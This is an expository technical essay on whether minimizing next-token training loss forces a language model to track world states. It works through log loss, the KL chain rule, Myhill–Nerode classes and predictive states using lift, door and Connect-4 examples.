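# Predicting training data optimally versus predicting correctly after every prefix

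## Prefixes, training loss and states of the world

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters to make its average prediction error as small as they can. People often argue that a program that predicted text perfectly would have to keep track of the world the text is about. In this argument, perfect prediction means being right after every sequence the world allows, whether or not anyone ever wrote it down, while the average error minimized in training depends only on which texts occur and how often.

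### Tokens, prefixes and log loss

The pieces of text are tokens, which may be characters, fragments of words or whole words. The modeller decides which to use, as *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) notes. A prefix is the sequence of tokens seen so far, and a continuation is any finite sequence that might follow it, including the empty one. After each prefix, the model outputs a next-token distribution. This assigns a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. The vocabulary includes a special end-of-sequence token, so the model can also predict that the text stops.

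For example, a lift might serve a ground floor and three floors above it. Each log starts with the lift at the ground floor and records U whenever it goes up one floor and D whenever it goes down one. The log UUD means that the lift went up two floors and then down one. After the prefix U, a model of these logs might give probability 0.75 to U and 0.25 to D, ignoring the chance that the log ends there.

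The usual measure of error is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. The model just described has a loss of 0.29 nats if the next token is U and 1.39 nats if it is D. The loss is zero when the model gives the actual token probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

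Suppose the lift, having gone up one floor, goes up again three times out of four. A model that predicts these frequencies has an expected loss of 0.56 nats after U. A model that gives each direction a probability of one half has an expected loss of 0.69, and an overconfident one that gives U a probability of 0.9 has 0.65. Predicting the true frequencies gives a lower expected loss than any other prediction, which is the main reason for using this measure. A model's excess loss is its expected loss minus the lowest possible value, here 0.13 nats for the even split and 0.09 for the overconfident model.

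The frequencies belong to the data distribution, written P, from which the training sequences come. It is a theoretical object. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) keeps it apart from the model whose parameters the researcher estimates, and both differ from the finite sample that a developer has on disk. The probability of a prefix under P is the probability that a sequence drawn from P begins with it, a definition that *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) spells out. Next-token probabilities are ratios of such prefix probabilities:

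P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x),

where x is the prefix, a is a token, and xa is the prefix with the token added. In the lift example every log that records a movement begins with U and three quarters of them begin with UU, which gives 0.75.

The division is defined only if P(x) is greater than zero. A prefix that meets this condition is a supported prefix. For any other prefix the ratio is zero over zero, so P determines no next-token distribution, and a formula that covers every prefix needs an added convention. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), for example, puts all the probability on the end-of-sequence token whenever the prefix has probability zero. This convention completes the formula but carries no information about lifts.

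A trained network has no such gaps. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) starts by informally defining a language model as a collection of next-token distributions, one after every string, a definition it says most papers take for granted. A network fits this definition because it gives next-token probabilities after any prefix. It therefore makes predictions even after prefixes for which the distribution that produced its training data has none to compare them with.

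### World states and the Myhill–Nerode theorem

The argument also needs a definition of "the state of the world", and computer science has long had one. Rosenberg (2006) describes the state of a system as the part of its history that it needs to behave correctly from now on. The lift's state is its current floor. The logs UUD and UDU record different journeys, but both journeys end on the first floor, from which the same movements are possible.

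A deterministic finite automaton makes the idea exact. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and token. It reads a sequence token by token, changes state as the table directs, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott presented it as a black box that answers yes or no to any finite string of symbols. They remarked that a real machine might have billions of internal states, but that the theory only requires the number to be finite. The mathematician John Myhill gave combination locks and cash registers as examples in his 1957 notes, which *Myhill, Church and Others* quotes.

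In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a world with rules as an automaton with one reject state that has no way out. All other states are accepting. A sequence is valid if it never leads to the reject state, so a single forbidden step makes the sequence invalid however it continues. The lift needs five states, one for each of the four floors and a reject state for logs that would take it above the top floor or below the bottom one. Board games with fixed rules and navigation on a street map fit the same scheme.

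Two prefixes share a world state if they allow the same continuations. Otherwise, there is at least one distinguishing continuation, which is valid after one prefix and invalid after the other. For example, the prefixes U and UU leave the lift on the first and second floors. Both allow either U or D as the next token, so looking one token ahead is not enough to distinguish them. The continuation UU distinguishes them because it is valid from the first floor but would take the lift above the top floor from the second.

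Two sequences belong to the same class exactly when no continuation distinguishes them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the valid sequences if and only if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class. Myhill's version dates from 1957, and the form used here derives from a theorem in Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). Rabin and Scott present the two versions together. Myhill's compares sequences by what may come before and after them, while Nerode's uses only what may come after, which gives fewer classes and is the natural choice for prediction.

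Any automaton for the valid sequences needs at least as many states as there are classes, because two prefixes that bring it to the same state must have the same valid continuations and so belong to the same class. Conversely, the classes themselves can serve as the states. The starting state is the class of the empty sequence, and reading a token a leads from the class of x to the class of xa. Any other prefix y in the class of x leads to the same state, because if a continuation distinguished xa from ya, putting a in front of it would give a continuation that distinguished x from y.

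Some sets of sequences have infinitely many classes. Rabin and Scott give the example of strings made up of some number of zeros, then a one, then the same number of zeros again. Any two opening runs of zeros with different lengths, such as three and four, belong to different classes, so no finite automaton can recognise the set. "Sharing a world state" still has a clear meaning here, but there are infinitely many states to track.

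The theorem also doesn't limit how long a distinguishing continuation may be. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A column is a legal move until it fills up, so any two boards without a full column allow the same seven moves, however different they are otherwise. They can be told apart only after enough further moves to fill a column on one board but not on the other. For the pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues draw, this takes at least four moves.

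### From prediction to a world model

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known statement of the informal argument in March 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023). He said that a system able to predict the next token well must "understand the underlying reality" from which the token came. In a public conversation that month with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, he used the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. He argued that a reader must have followed the plot to predict that name. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports his more general claim that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

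Sutskever was speaking informally. Spelled out so that the conclusion follows, the argument runs:

1. A process in the world produces the text, and the state of that process settles what can come next.
2. Any two different states differ in what can follow: some continuation is valid after one and invalid after the other.
3. *The model's prediction is right after every prefix.*
4. So if two prefixes lead to different states, the model's predictions must come apart somewhere along a distinguishing continuation.
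5. So the model's predictions depend on the state of the world, and a program of which this is true keeps track of that state.

Only the italicised premise is about the model, so all of the conclusion's claims about the model come from it. The premise about differing states is true by definition when world states are the equivalence classes of the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

Vafa and colleagues prove a precise version. They say that a model has exact next-token prediction if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly those tokens that the rules allow. A model has this property, they show, if and only if the continuations it can generate after each valid sequence are exactly the valid ones. The reasoning is step by step: a continuation is valid when each of its tokens is allowed at its turn, and the model can generate it when each of its tokens has positive probability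 at its turn, so agreement on single tokens everywhere yields agreement on whole continuations. (Trained networks tend to give every token at least a sliver of probability, and in practice the authors count a token as predicted only above a small threshold.)

The conclusion no longer follows if the predictions are correct after nearly every prefix rather than every prefix, as their Connect-4 variant shows. A program that gives each column a probability of one seventh, whatever the earlier moves, has no information about the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, it predicts only legal moves in more than 99 per cent of states, because no column is full in those states.

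Sutskever told Huang that the more accurately a network predicts the next word, the higher the fidelity of what it learns about the world. That may well be true as an empirical tendency, but it concerns accuracy on text from the internet, and the numbered argument requires correctness on prefixes well beyond such text. He has since been less optimistic about how far this learning extends. Patel (2025), in *Ilya Sutskever*, quotes him as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

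### Three meanings of perfect prediction

"Perfect prediction" can mean any of the following:

- the model has the lowest possible average loss on the data distribution;
- its prediction is right after every supported prefix;
- its prediction is right after every valid prefix.

A model has the lowest possible average loss if and only if it predicts correctly after every supported prefix, where "correctly" means matching the frequencies of the source. After any one prefix, the expected loss is at its minimum only if the model's probabilities equal those of P. The average loss weights each prefix by how often it occurs, so an error raises it if and only if the prefix is supported. The equivalence does not hold for models that are merely close to the optimum, since a large error after a rare prefix may raise the average loss very little.

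Predicting correctly after every valid prefix is a stronger requirement than predicting the training data optimally. Every supported prefix is valid because the data follow the rules of the world, but some valid prefixes may not be supported. Suppose the third floor, the top one, is empty and nobody ever sends the lift there. The log UUU is then valid but has probability zero. Two models could make the same optimal predictions on every log that can occur and still differ after UUU. One might predict D with certainty, while the other gives D and U a probability of one half each, even though the lift can't go any higher. Both models have the lowest possible average loss, so training loss gives no reason to prefer the first.

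The empty floor also shows that a prediction can be "right" in two senses. It can follow the rules of the world, giving positive probability to every token that may validly come next and to no other, which is the standard in the definition of exact next-token prediction. It can also match the frequencies of the source, meaning the proportions in which tokens actually follow. After the prefix UU, the rules allow another U, but its frequency is zero because the lift never goes on to the third floor. A model that is optimal on the data is therefore wrong by the rules after UU, even though this prefix is very common. A model that gave equal probability to every allowed token would satisfy the rules after every prefix but have a needlessly high loss.

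Both standards appear in Sutskever's conversation with Huang. His detective novel example suggests that the prediction has to get a fact right. In the same talk, according to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a language model's task as predicting how a random piece of internet text with a given beginning would continue. That task is about frequencies, so where most writers make the same mistake, the correct prediction includes the mistake.

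If every valid prefix is supported, a condition known as full support, then a token has positive probability under P exactly when the rules allow it. A model with the lowest possible average loss is then right after every valid prefix, whether the standard is matching the frequencies or satisfying the rules, so the italicised premise follows from optimal training. Some authors make the stronger assumption that P gives positive probability to every string, valid or not. The lift with the empty floor fails both conditions.

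## How the training loss weighs each prefix

An error after a common prefix raises the average loss more than the same error after a rare one. The chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence splits a model's excess loss into one term for each prefix, weighted by that prefix's probability.

### Excess loss after a single prefix

Let Q(a | x) be the probability that the model gives to token a after prefix x, where the data distribution gives P(a | x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P after x is

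D(x) = Σ P(a | x) ln [P(a | x) / Q(a | x)],

where the sum runs over the tokens that can follow x in the data. This is the model's excess loss after x. Its expected loss there is the average of −ln Q(a | x), the lowest possible expected loss is the average of −ln P(a | x), and D(x) is the difference. For the lift model that gives each direction a probability of one half after U, the formula gives 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5), which is the 0.13 nats found earlier.

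The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. This follows from the fact that ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting Q(a | x)/P(a | x) for t and averaging over the tokens that can follow x shows that −D(x) is at most the total probability Q assigns to those tokens, minus one. That total can't exceed one, so D(x) can't be negative. For D(x) to be zero, every ratio must equal one, so Q must assign zero probability to all other tokens.

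### From single prefixes to whole sequences

The probability that a model gives to a sequence is a product. It has one factor for each token, including the end-of-sequence token, and each factor is the probability of that token after the prefix before it. The same is true of P. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so for any one sequence

ln [P(sequence) / Q(sequence)] = Σ ln [P(a | x) / Q(a | x)],

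with one term for each position. Averaged over sequences drawn from P, the left side is the model's excess loss per sequence. On the right, the terms for a particular prefix x appear only in sequences that begin with x, and these have probability P(x). Within those sequences the next token follows P(a | x), so the average of the terms is D(x). Adding up over all prefixes gives the chain rule:

excess loss per sequence = Σ P(x) D(x).

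For example, suppose every lift log records three movements and, as before, nobody goes to the third floor. Then the only possible logs are UUD, which occurs three quarters of the time, and UDU, which occurs one quarter of the time. Suppose a model gives each direction a probability of 0.5 after U. After UU, it gives D 0.9 and U 0.1. Its probabilities are correct after every other supported prefix.

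| Prefix | Weight P(x) | Divergence D(x), nats | Contribution, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 1 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| UU | 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.079 |
| UD | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| UUD | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| UDU | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| UUU | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.210 nats per log. Comparing whole logs gives the same figure. The model assigns UUD a probability of 0.45 and UDU a probability of 0.5, and 0.75 ln(0.75/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.210.

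*The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij et al., 2024) proves the formula for any two language models, provided the expected loss of Q is finite. The proof subtracts one expected loss from another, which is undefined if both are infinite. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes the more general rule for two variables from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory and notes that the rule also allows infinite divergences.

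Malagutti and colleagues also point out that the prefix probabilities don't generally add up to one. In the table they add up to four, because the model makes four predictions per log: three movements and the end. Dividing by four gives the excess loss per token, here 0.052 nats, and turns each weight into the share of all predictions that the model makes right after that prefix.

### Where the optimum is unique

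No term in the sum is negative, so the excess loss is zero only if every term is zero. If x is supported, P(x) is positive, so D(x) must be zero, which leaves only one optimal prediction after x. If x is unsupported, P(x) is zero, so the term is zero whatever the model predicts.

In an appendix to *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) state the same result for a setting in which a hidden task generates each prompt. The best prediction in this setting is the Bayes predictor, which averages over the possible tasks, weighted by their probability given the prompt. They show that minimizing population cross-entropy, the expected log loss under the data distribution, yields the Bayes predictor on supported prompts, which are those with nonzero probability. For a prompt of probability zero, the loss "places no restriction" on the prediction. They add that finite data, limited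 model capacity or imperfect optimization can prevent a trained model from matching the Bayes predictor exactly, even on supported prompts.

A model that is optimal on the data also never generates an unsupported prefix, because it gives probability zero to the step leading there, such as the third U in UUU. Its predictions after UUU matter only if someone else supplies that prefix.

The weights depend on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. With P first, the loss weights each prefix by how often it occurs in the data. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that reversing the order means drawing the training prefixes from the model. This requires the target's next-token probabilities after whatever the model generates. Another model can supply these, but a collection of human text can't, because it contains only the continuations that people wrote.

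*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also uses the chain rule to limit errors over longer continuations, in blocks of k tokens. Each next-token divergence counts toward at most k overlapping blocks, so the divergence over a block, averaged over starting positions, is at most k times the excess loss per token. If the excess loss is 0.001 nats per token, blocks of 50 tokens have an average divergence of at most 0.05 nats. The prefixes in this average come from the data distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to a continuation of UUU.

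### The cost of an error in a rare situation

Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so it is often more useful to consider a situation, which is a set of prefixes that require the same prediction. A situation's weight is the sum of the weights of its prefixes.

Suppose a situation arises once in 10^9 positions and the next token is then certain. A model that gives this token a probability of 0.01 has a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, at each such position. All of this is excess loss, since a correct prediction would have a loss of zero, but it adds only 4.6 × 10^-9 nats per token when averaged over all positions. If the situation never arises, the error adds nothing to the average, even if the model gives the correct token zero probability.

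A very small error in a common situation can raise the average loss just as much. Suppose that in one position out of 100, two tokens are equally likely, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.5005 and 0.4995. The divergence is about 5 × 10^-7 nats at each of these positions, or about 5 × 10^-9 nats per token overall. Correcting this error would lower the average loss slightly more than correcting the prediction in the rare situation.

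A low average loss therefore guarantees little about rare situations. If the excess loss is E nats per token, a situation that makes up a share f of all positions can have an average divergence of up to E/f. Suppose the excess loss is 0.001 nats per token and only one token can come next in some situation. The model could give that token a probability of 0.01 in any one such situation that arises less than once in about 4,600 positions. It may well do better, since what a network learns from common text often carries over to rare text, but the average loss alone doesn't show this.

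Only a prefix's frequency determines its weight in the training loss. Logs of a lift on fire and logs of a lift stopping at a seldom-used floor count the same if they are equally rare. A developer can give the fire logs more weight by repeating them in the training set, but this also changes the frequencies that an optimal model predicts.

### Omitted tokens and leaked probability

Leaving out a token that occurs can raise the loss far more than including one that doesn't. If the model gives probability zero to a token that sometimes follows a supported prefix, its loss is infinite whenever that token appears, so its average loss is infinite too, however rare the prefix is.

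Suppose instead that the model gives a total probability of δ to tokens that never follow x in the data, and reduces the probabilities of the others in proportion. Each token a that can follow x then has probability (1 − δ)P(a | x), so D(x) = −ln(1 − δ), which is about δ when δ is small. The excess loss is about 0.01 nats when δ is 1 per cent, and only 0.69 nats even when the model puts half its probability on tokens that never follow x.

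The same holds for whole sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* includes a proof that if a model gives a total probability Z to the sequences that can occur, then removing all the others and rescaling lowers the excess loss by exactly −log Z, regardless of how good the model was to begin with. If a model gives impossible tokens a total probability of 0.0001 at every step, nearly 10 per cent of the 1,000-token sequences it generates will contain at least one, yet this adds only 0.0001 nats per token to the loss.

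The infinite penalty applies only to a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the lift goes on from the second floor to the third once in every 1,000 departures, and the model gives this movement a probability of one in a million. The excess loss is then only 0.006 nats per departure. The opposite mistake, giving a probability of one in 1,000 to a movement that never happens, adds even less, 0.001 nats per departure.

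Before neural networks became standard, the infinite penalty was a practical problem for language models based on counts. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens, based on how often each token followed them in the training text. As Malagutti and colleagues explain, such a model gives probability zero to any string containing a run of n tokens that the training text lacks. A single new combination in a test text therefore makes the model's loss infinite. To avoid this, modellers used smoothing, which moves some probability to combinations missing from the training text. The simplest method adds a constant to every count. If the lift logs contain UU 750 times, always followed by D, adding one to each count gives D a probability of 751/753 and gives U and the end of the log 1/753 each. If D is the only possible token after UU, this smoothing adds about 0.003 nats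 to the loss there.

This kind of smoothing gives U the same probability whether the movement is impossible or merely missing from the logs. Malagutti and colleagues prove that, for n-gram models, adding a constant to the counts is equivalent to label smoothing, which pulls a model's predictions towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Developers also use label smoothing to train neural networks.

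### The support of the data and the support of the model

The support of a distribution is the set of strings to which it gives positive probability. A neural language model usually produces its probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides each result by their sum. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has positive probability after every prefix. The model's support therefore contains every finite string, whatever the training data.

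This means a softmax network can't be exactly optimal on the data if some token never follows some supported prefix. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyzes this for the loss on a finite training set, which is a sum over the set's distinct prefixes, each weighted by its frequency. A prefix that P supports but the sample lacks has weight zero. His example is the prefix "She is excellent at her role as a", after which "doctor" or "lawyer" may appear but "run" will not. With finite parameters, the model always gives "run" some probability, so the loss stays above its minimum. In the linear models he studies, the loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum if the parameters grow in a suitable direction and the data meet certain conditions.

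In most text, nobody knows exactly which strings have probability zero, but tokenization provides a clear case. Byte-pair encoding, the most common method, converts a given text into one particular sequence of tokens, even when other sequences would spell the same characters. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a single token for "than", so it never encodes that word as "tha" followed by "n". Only one of the hundreds of ways to spell "Hello, world" in tokens can appear in training data. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* nevertheless finds that models give some probability to all the others, and that removing it improves the likelihood of held-out text for several models. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) reports that trained models give these impossible encodings very low probabilities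 compared with the valid ones.

A positive probability from the network is therefore no evidence that a string occurs in the data, or even that it is valid. A network trained on the lift logs gives positive probability to UUU, which is valid but never occurs, and to UUUU, which is invalid because it would take the lift above the top floor. Full support is a condition on P, so a network's output probabilities can't establish it.

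## When different states of the world can be merged without cost

A model that is optimal on the data must predict correctly after every supported prefix. It doesn't have to distinguish between two such prefixes if every continuation has the same probability after both, even if the rules of the world treat them differently.

### A door that nobody opens

Suppose a log records what happens at a door. The token L means someone locks the door, U means someone unlocks it, w means someone walks past, and o means someone opens it and lets it fall shut. Every log starts with the door locked. People may lock a locked door or unlock an unlocked one, so L, U and w are always valid, but o is valid only when the door is unlocked. Apart from the reject state, this world has two states, locked and unlocked. The most recent L or U determines the current state, and o is a distinguishing continuation.

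In the data, L, U and w each have a probability of 1/3 at every step, whatever came before, and nobody ever opens the door. If we ignore the end of the log, the optimal prediction is therefore the same after L as after U. This also holds for longer continuations, since any sequence of k tokens made up of L, U and w has probability (1/3)^k after every supported prefix, and any sequence containing o has probability zero. A program that ignores the log and always gives L, U and w equal probabilities therefore merges the two states with zero excess loss.

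Anyone who knows what L and U mean could work out from one of these logs whether the door is locked. The training loss neither rewards nor penalizes a model for doing so. Nothing else in the data depends on whether the door is locked, so tracking it doesn't improve the model's predictions. A network could still record the lock's state in its internal activity without changing its loss, as long as its predictions stayed the same.

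Engineers use the same freedom to make circuits smaller. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2021) studies two machines in a chain, where the output of the first is the only input of the second. A smaller machine can replace the second if and only if it gives the same outputs for every sequence that the first can produce.

### Predictive states

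Two supported prefixes are in the same predictive state if and only if the data distribution gives each continuation the same probability after both. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies structure in random processes, where a predictive state is usually called a "causal state". Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same causal state if and only if they have the same conditional distribution of futures. Their histories go back infinitely far, whereas a prefix has a first token. They also assume the process is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time.

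One way to build the causal states is to group histories that give the same probabilities for the next token, then split these groups by the probabilities of the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. Each step can split groups but never joins them, and the causal states are the groups reached in the limit. Two histories can therefore give the same probabilities for the next token, or for the next 20 tokens, and still belong to different causal states.

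Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state is as useful for predicting the future as the entire history. They also show that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must refine the causal states, meaning that each of its groups lies inside a single causal state, apart from histories with a total probability of zero. An optimal predictor may thus split a causal state into smaller groups, but it can't merge two causal states.

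*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a related notion from machine learning, the belief state, as any function of the tokens so far that is as informative about the future as the tokens themselves. The full prefix is trivially a belief state, and the predictive state is the coarsest one.

A later paper by Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, describes the construction as analogous to Nerode's equivalence classes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) goes further and treats the relation behind the Myhill–Nerode metrics of Vafa and colleagues as the same one that defines causal states. The two relations have the same form but compare different things. World states depend on which continuations the rules allow, while predictive states depend on how probable each continuation is in the data. The door logs, for example,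 have two world states but only one predictive state.

Predictive states also do not determine how a network arranges its computation. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies networks trained on constrained random walks across a grid. The optimal prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to a target and the time remaining, so two walkers in different places can share a predictive state. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the first attention block extracted this information and later layers turned it into predictions. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, reached the same optimal loss without computing this information in a separate stage.

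### The cost of merging

Now suppose people occasionally open the door. When the door is unlocked, o has a small probability η, w has probability 1/3 − η, and L and U still have probability 1/3 each. When it is locked, the probabilities are the same as before. Locking and unlocking are still equally likely, so over a long log the door is unlocked half the time.

A model that merges the two states has to use one next-token distribution for both. Its expected loss then depends only on how often each token occurs overall, so the best single distribution is the average of the two correct ones. It gives o a probability of η/2, w a probability of 1/3 − η/2, and L and U 1/3 each. The excess loss per token is the average of ln(correct probability / merged probability), which has the following parts:

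| State and next token | Share of all tokens | Correct / merged probability | Contribution for small η, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, o | η/2 | 2 | (η/2) ln 2 |
| Unlocked, w | 1/6 − η/2 | (1/3 − η) / (1/3 − η/2) | −η/4 |
| Locked, w | 1/6 | (1/3) / (1/3 − η/2) | +η/4 |
| Either state, L or U | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions of w use the approximation ln(1 + t) ≈ t, and they cancel. This leaves a cost of about

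(η/2) ln 2 nats per token,

and the error in this approximation is only about 3η²/8. In other words, openings make up a share η/2 of all tokens, and at each one the merged model gives o half the probability it should, which costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

If people open the unlocked door once in 1,000 steps (η = 10^-3), merging raises the loss by 3.5 × 10^-4 nats per token. If they open it once in a million steps (η = 10^-6), the increase is 3.5 × 10^-7. The lowest possible loss in this example is about 1.1 nats per token, nearly all of it from uncertainty about whether L, U or w comes next.

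The loss added by merging the states also depends on how common each state is. If the door is unlocked a fraction u of the time, the same steps give an added loss of uη ln(1/u). With u = 0.01 and η = 10^-3, this is 4.6 × 10^-5 nats per token, about an eighth of the added loss when the two states are equally common.

These figures are for the merged model with the lowest loss. A merged model that always gave o probability zero would have infinite loss as soon as someone opened the door. The lowest-loss model instead gives o a probability of η/2 after L, when the door cannot be opened. This is an error under the rules, but for η = 10^-6 the invalid token's probability is only one in two million.

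Merging states saves memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory that exact prediction requires by the entropy of the predictive state, which they call statistical complexity. If nobody ever opens the door, there is one predictive state and the statistical complexity is zero bits. For any positive η there are two equally common states, so it jumps to one bit, but the benefit of that bit grows only in proportion to η. In their 2000 paper, they suggest studying this trade-off by finding the smallest machine for each level of predictive accuracy. For the door with η = 10^-6, a one-state machine, which has no memory, is within 3.5 × 10^-7 nats per token of the optimum.

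### When an exact optimum must separate states

A model with zero excess loss matches P after every supported prefix. Three general results follow from this, where x and y are supported prefixes.

*If some continuation has different probabilities after x and after y, the model can't merge them.* The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it. If a continuation z has positive probability after x, every prefix along z is supported, so the model matches P at each step and gives z the probability P(z | x). If z has probability zero after x, the prefix before its first zero-probability token is still supported, so the model also gives that token, and therefore z, probability zero. The same holds for y. If P(z | x) and P(z | y) differ, so do the model's probabilities for z, and its next-token predictions after x and y must differ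 somewhere along z, though not necessarily at the first token.

*One supported distinguishing continuation is enough to keep x and y apart.* Suppose z is valid after x but not after y, and xz occurs in the data with positive probability. Then P(z | x) is positive, but P(z | y) is zero because the data follow the rules and so never contain yz. The model therefore can't merge x and y.

In the lift with the empty top floor, the continuation UU distinguishes the first floor from the second, but it never occurs from the first floor in the data because nobody goes to the third. DD also distinguishes them, because it is valid from the second floor but would take the lift below the ground floor from the first. If the logs include journeys that begin with UUDD, that alone requires an optimal model to keep the two floors apart.

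Differences in frequency can also separate states, so a distinguishing continuation isn't always necessary. Suppose the door belongs to a shop, and more people walk past when the shop is open and the door is unlocked. Then w has a higher probability after U than after L, and an optimal model must keep the two states apart even if nobody ever opens the door. In that case, the model still gives o a probability of zero after U, so it doesn't predict that only the unlocked door can open.

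*If every valid token has positive probability after every valid prefix, an optimal model recovers all the rules.* The empty prefix has probability 1. If a valid prefix x has positive probability and a is a valid next token, then P(xa) = P(x)P(a | x) is also positive. By induction, every valid prefix has positive probability, so the data have full support. An optimal model then has exact next-token prediction in the sense of Vafa and colleagues, and it can generate all the valid continuations and no others.

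Under this condition, two prefixes in the same predictive state always share a world state. If every continuation has the same probability after x as after y, then the same continuations have positive probability after both prefixes. These are the valid continuations, so x and y are in the same world state. A world state may contain several predictive states.

The condition sets no minimum for the probabilities, so the door satisfies it even when η is 10^-6. But the conclusion holds only if the excess loss is exactly zero. A model whose loss is 3.5 × 10^-7 nats per token above the optimum may have merged the only two states.

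### When the data split one world state

To predict the data optimally, a model may also have to distinguish between prefixes with the same valid continuations. Suppose two sequences of moves in a board game lead to the same position, with the same player to move, so the same continuations are valid after both. If one sequence is typical of strong players and the other of beginners, the next moves have different probabilities, and the two prefixes belong to different predictive states.

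For example, suppose there are two sensible moves in this position. Strong players choose the better one 90 per cent of the time and beginners 50 per cent of the time, and the earlier moves reveal which kind of player it is. If both kinds are equally common, a model that uses only the position minimises its expected loss by giving the better move a probability of 0.7, which results in a loss of 0.61 nats. A model that also uses the player's skill has an expected loss of 0.33 nats for strong players and 0.69 for beginners, an average of 0.51. Ignoring skill therefore raises the expected loss by an average of 0.10 nats each time the position comes up.

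This is about 300 times the increase in average loss per token from merging the locked and unlocked doors when η is 10^-3. Training can therefore favor distinguishing two kinds of player, whom the rules treat the same, much more strongly than distinguishing two states in which the rules allow different actions.

A model can split a world state in this way and still follow the rules. If strong players and beginners both make every legal move at least occasionally, the model gives every legal move a positive probability in both cases, though the probabilities differ. But if strong players never make a certain legal blunder, an optimal model gives that blunder probability zero after a strong player's moves and a positive probability after a beginner's, as if the same position allowed different moves depending on who had reached it.

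Splitting and merging can occur in the same data. If nobody in the shop example ever opens the door, but people who have just turned the key twice are more likely to turn it again, an optimal model must keep track of how often people turn the key. It still doesn't need to predict that the door can open.

### Continuations that distinguish states only later

Even when the data cover everything, two world states may allow the same continuations for a long time before the rules distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues describe this with two sets. The Myhill–Nerode interior of a pair of states contains the continuations that are valid from both. The Myhill–Nerode boundary contains the continuations that are valid from one state and become invalid from the other only at the last token, so everything before that token belongs to the interior.

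The boundary from the unlocked state to the locked one consists of o, wo, wwo and so on. Someone may walk past any number of times first, but the sequences can't include an L or a U, because either would put both doors in the same state and nothing after that could distinguish them. In the other direction, the boundary is empty, because everything that is valid when the door is locked is also valid when it is unlocked.

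Every continuation that distinguishes two states begins with a boundary continuation, and data that support the whole continuation also support its beginning. An optimal model must therefore keep two states apart if the data support even one sequence on their boundary after a prefix that leads to the state where that sequence is valid. Interior sequences are valid from both states by definition, so they can separate the states only by how often they occur from each.

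Interiors are very large in cumulative Connect-4, a variant of the game from Vafa and colleagues in which the world state is the number of discs in each of the seven columns. On a board with 1,000 rows, any two positions with fewer than 500 discs in every column allow the same moves for at least the next 500 turns. Even for the much smaller pair of boards illustrated in the paper, the boundary includes continuations as long as 30 moves.

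The uniform guesser, which always gives each column a probability of one seventh, has a success rate of over 99 per cent because the columns are so tall. A column can hold from zero to 1,000 discs, and it is full in only one of these 1,001 cases. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore (1,000/1,001)^7, or 99.3 per cent. On an ordinary Connect-4 board, which has six rows, the share would be (6/7)^7, or 34 per cent.

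But the training loss depends on how often positions occur in games, which a count of states doesn't show. Suppose players choose at random among the columns that still have room. By a rough calculation, the first column typically fills up when about 300 of the 7,000 moves remain. From then on the uniform guesser gives some probability to full columns, and by the last few dozen moves it gives them most of it. Averaged over the game, this adds about 0.02 nats per move to a lowest possible loss of about 1.92. A program that keeps no count of the discs therefore has a loss only about 1 per cent higher than an optimal model, which would have to count them.

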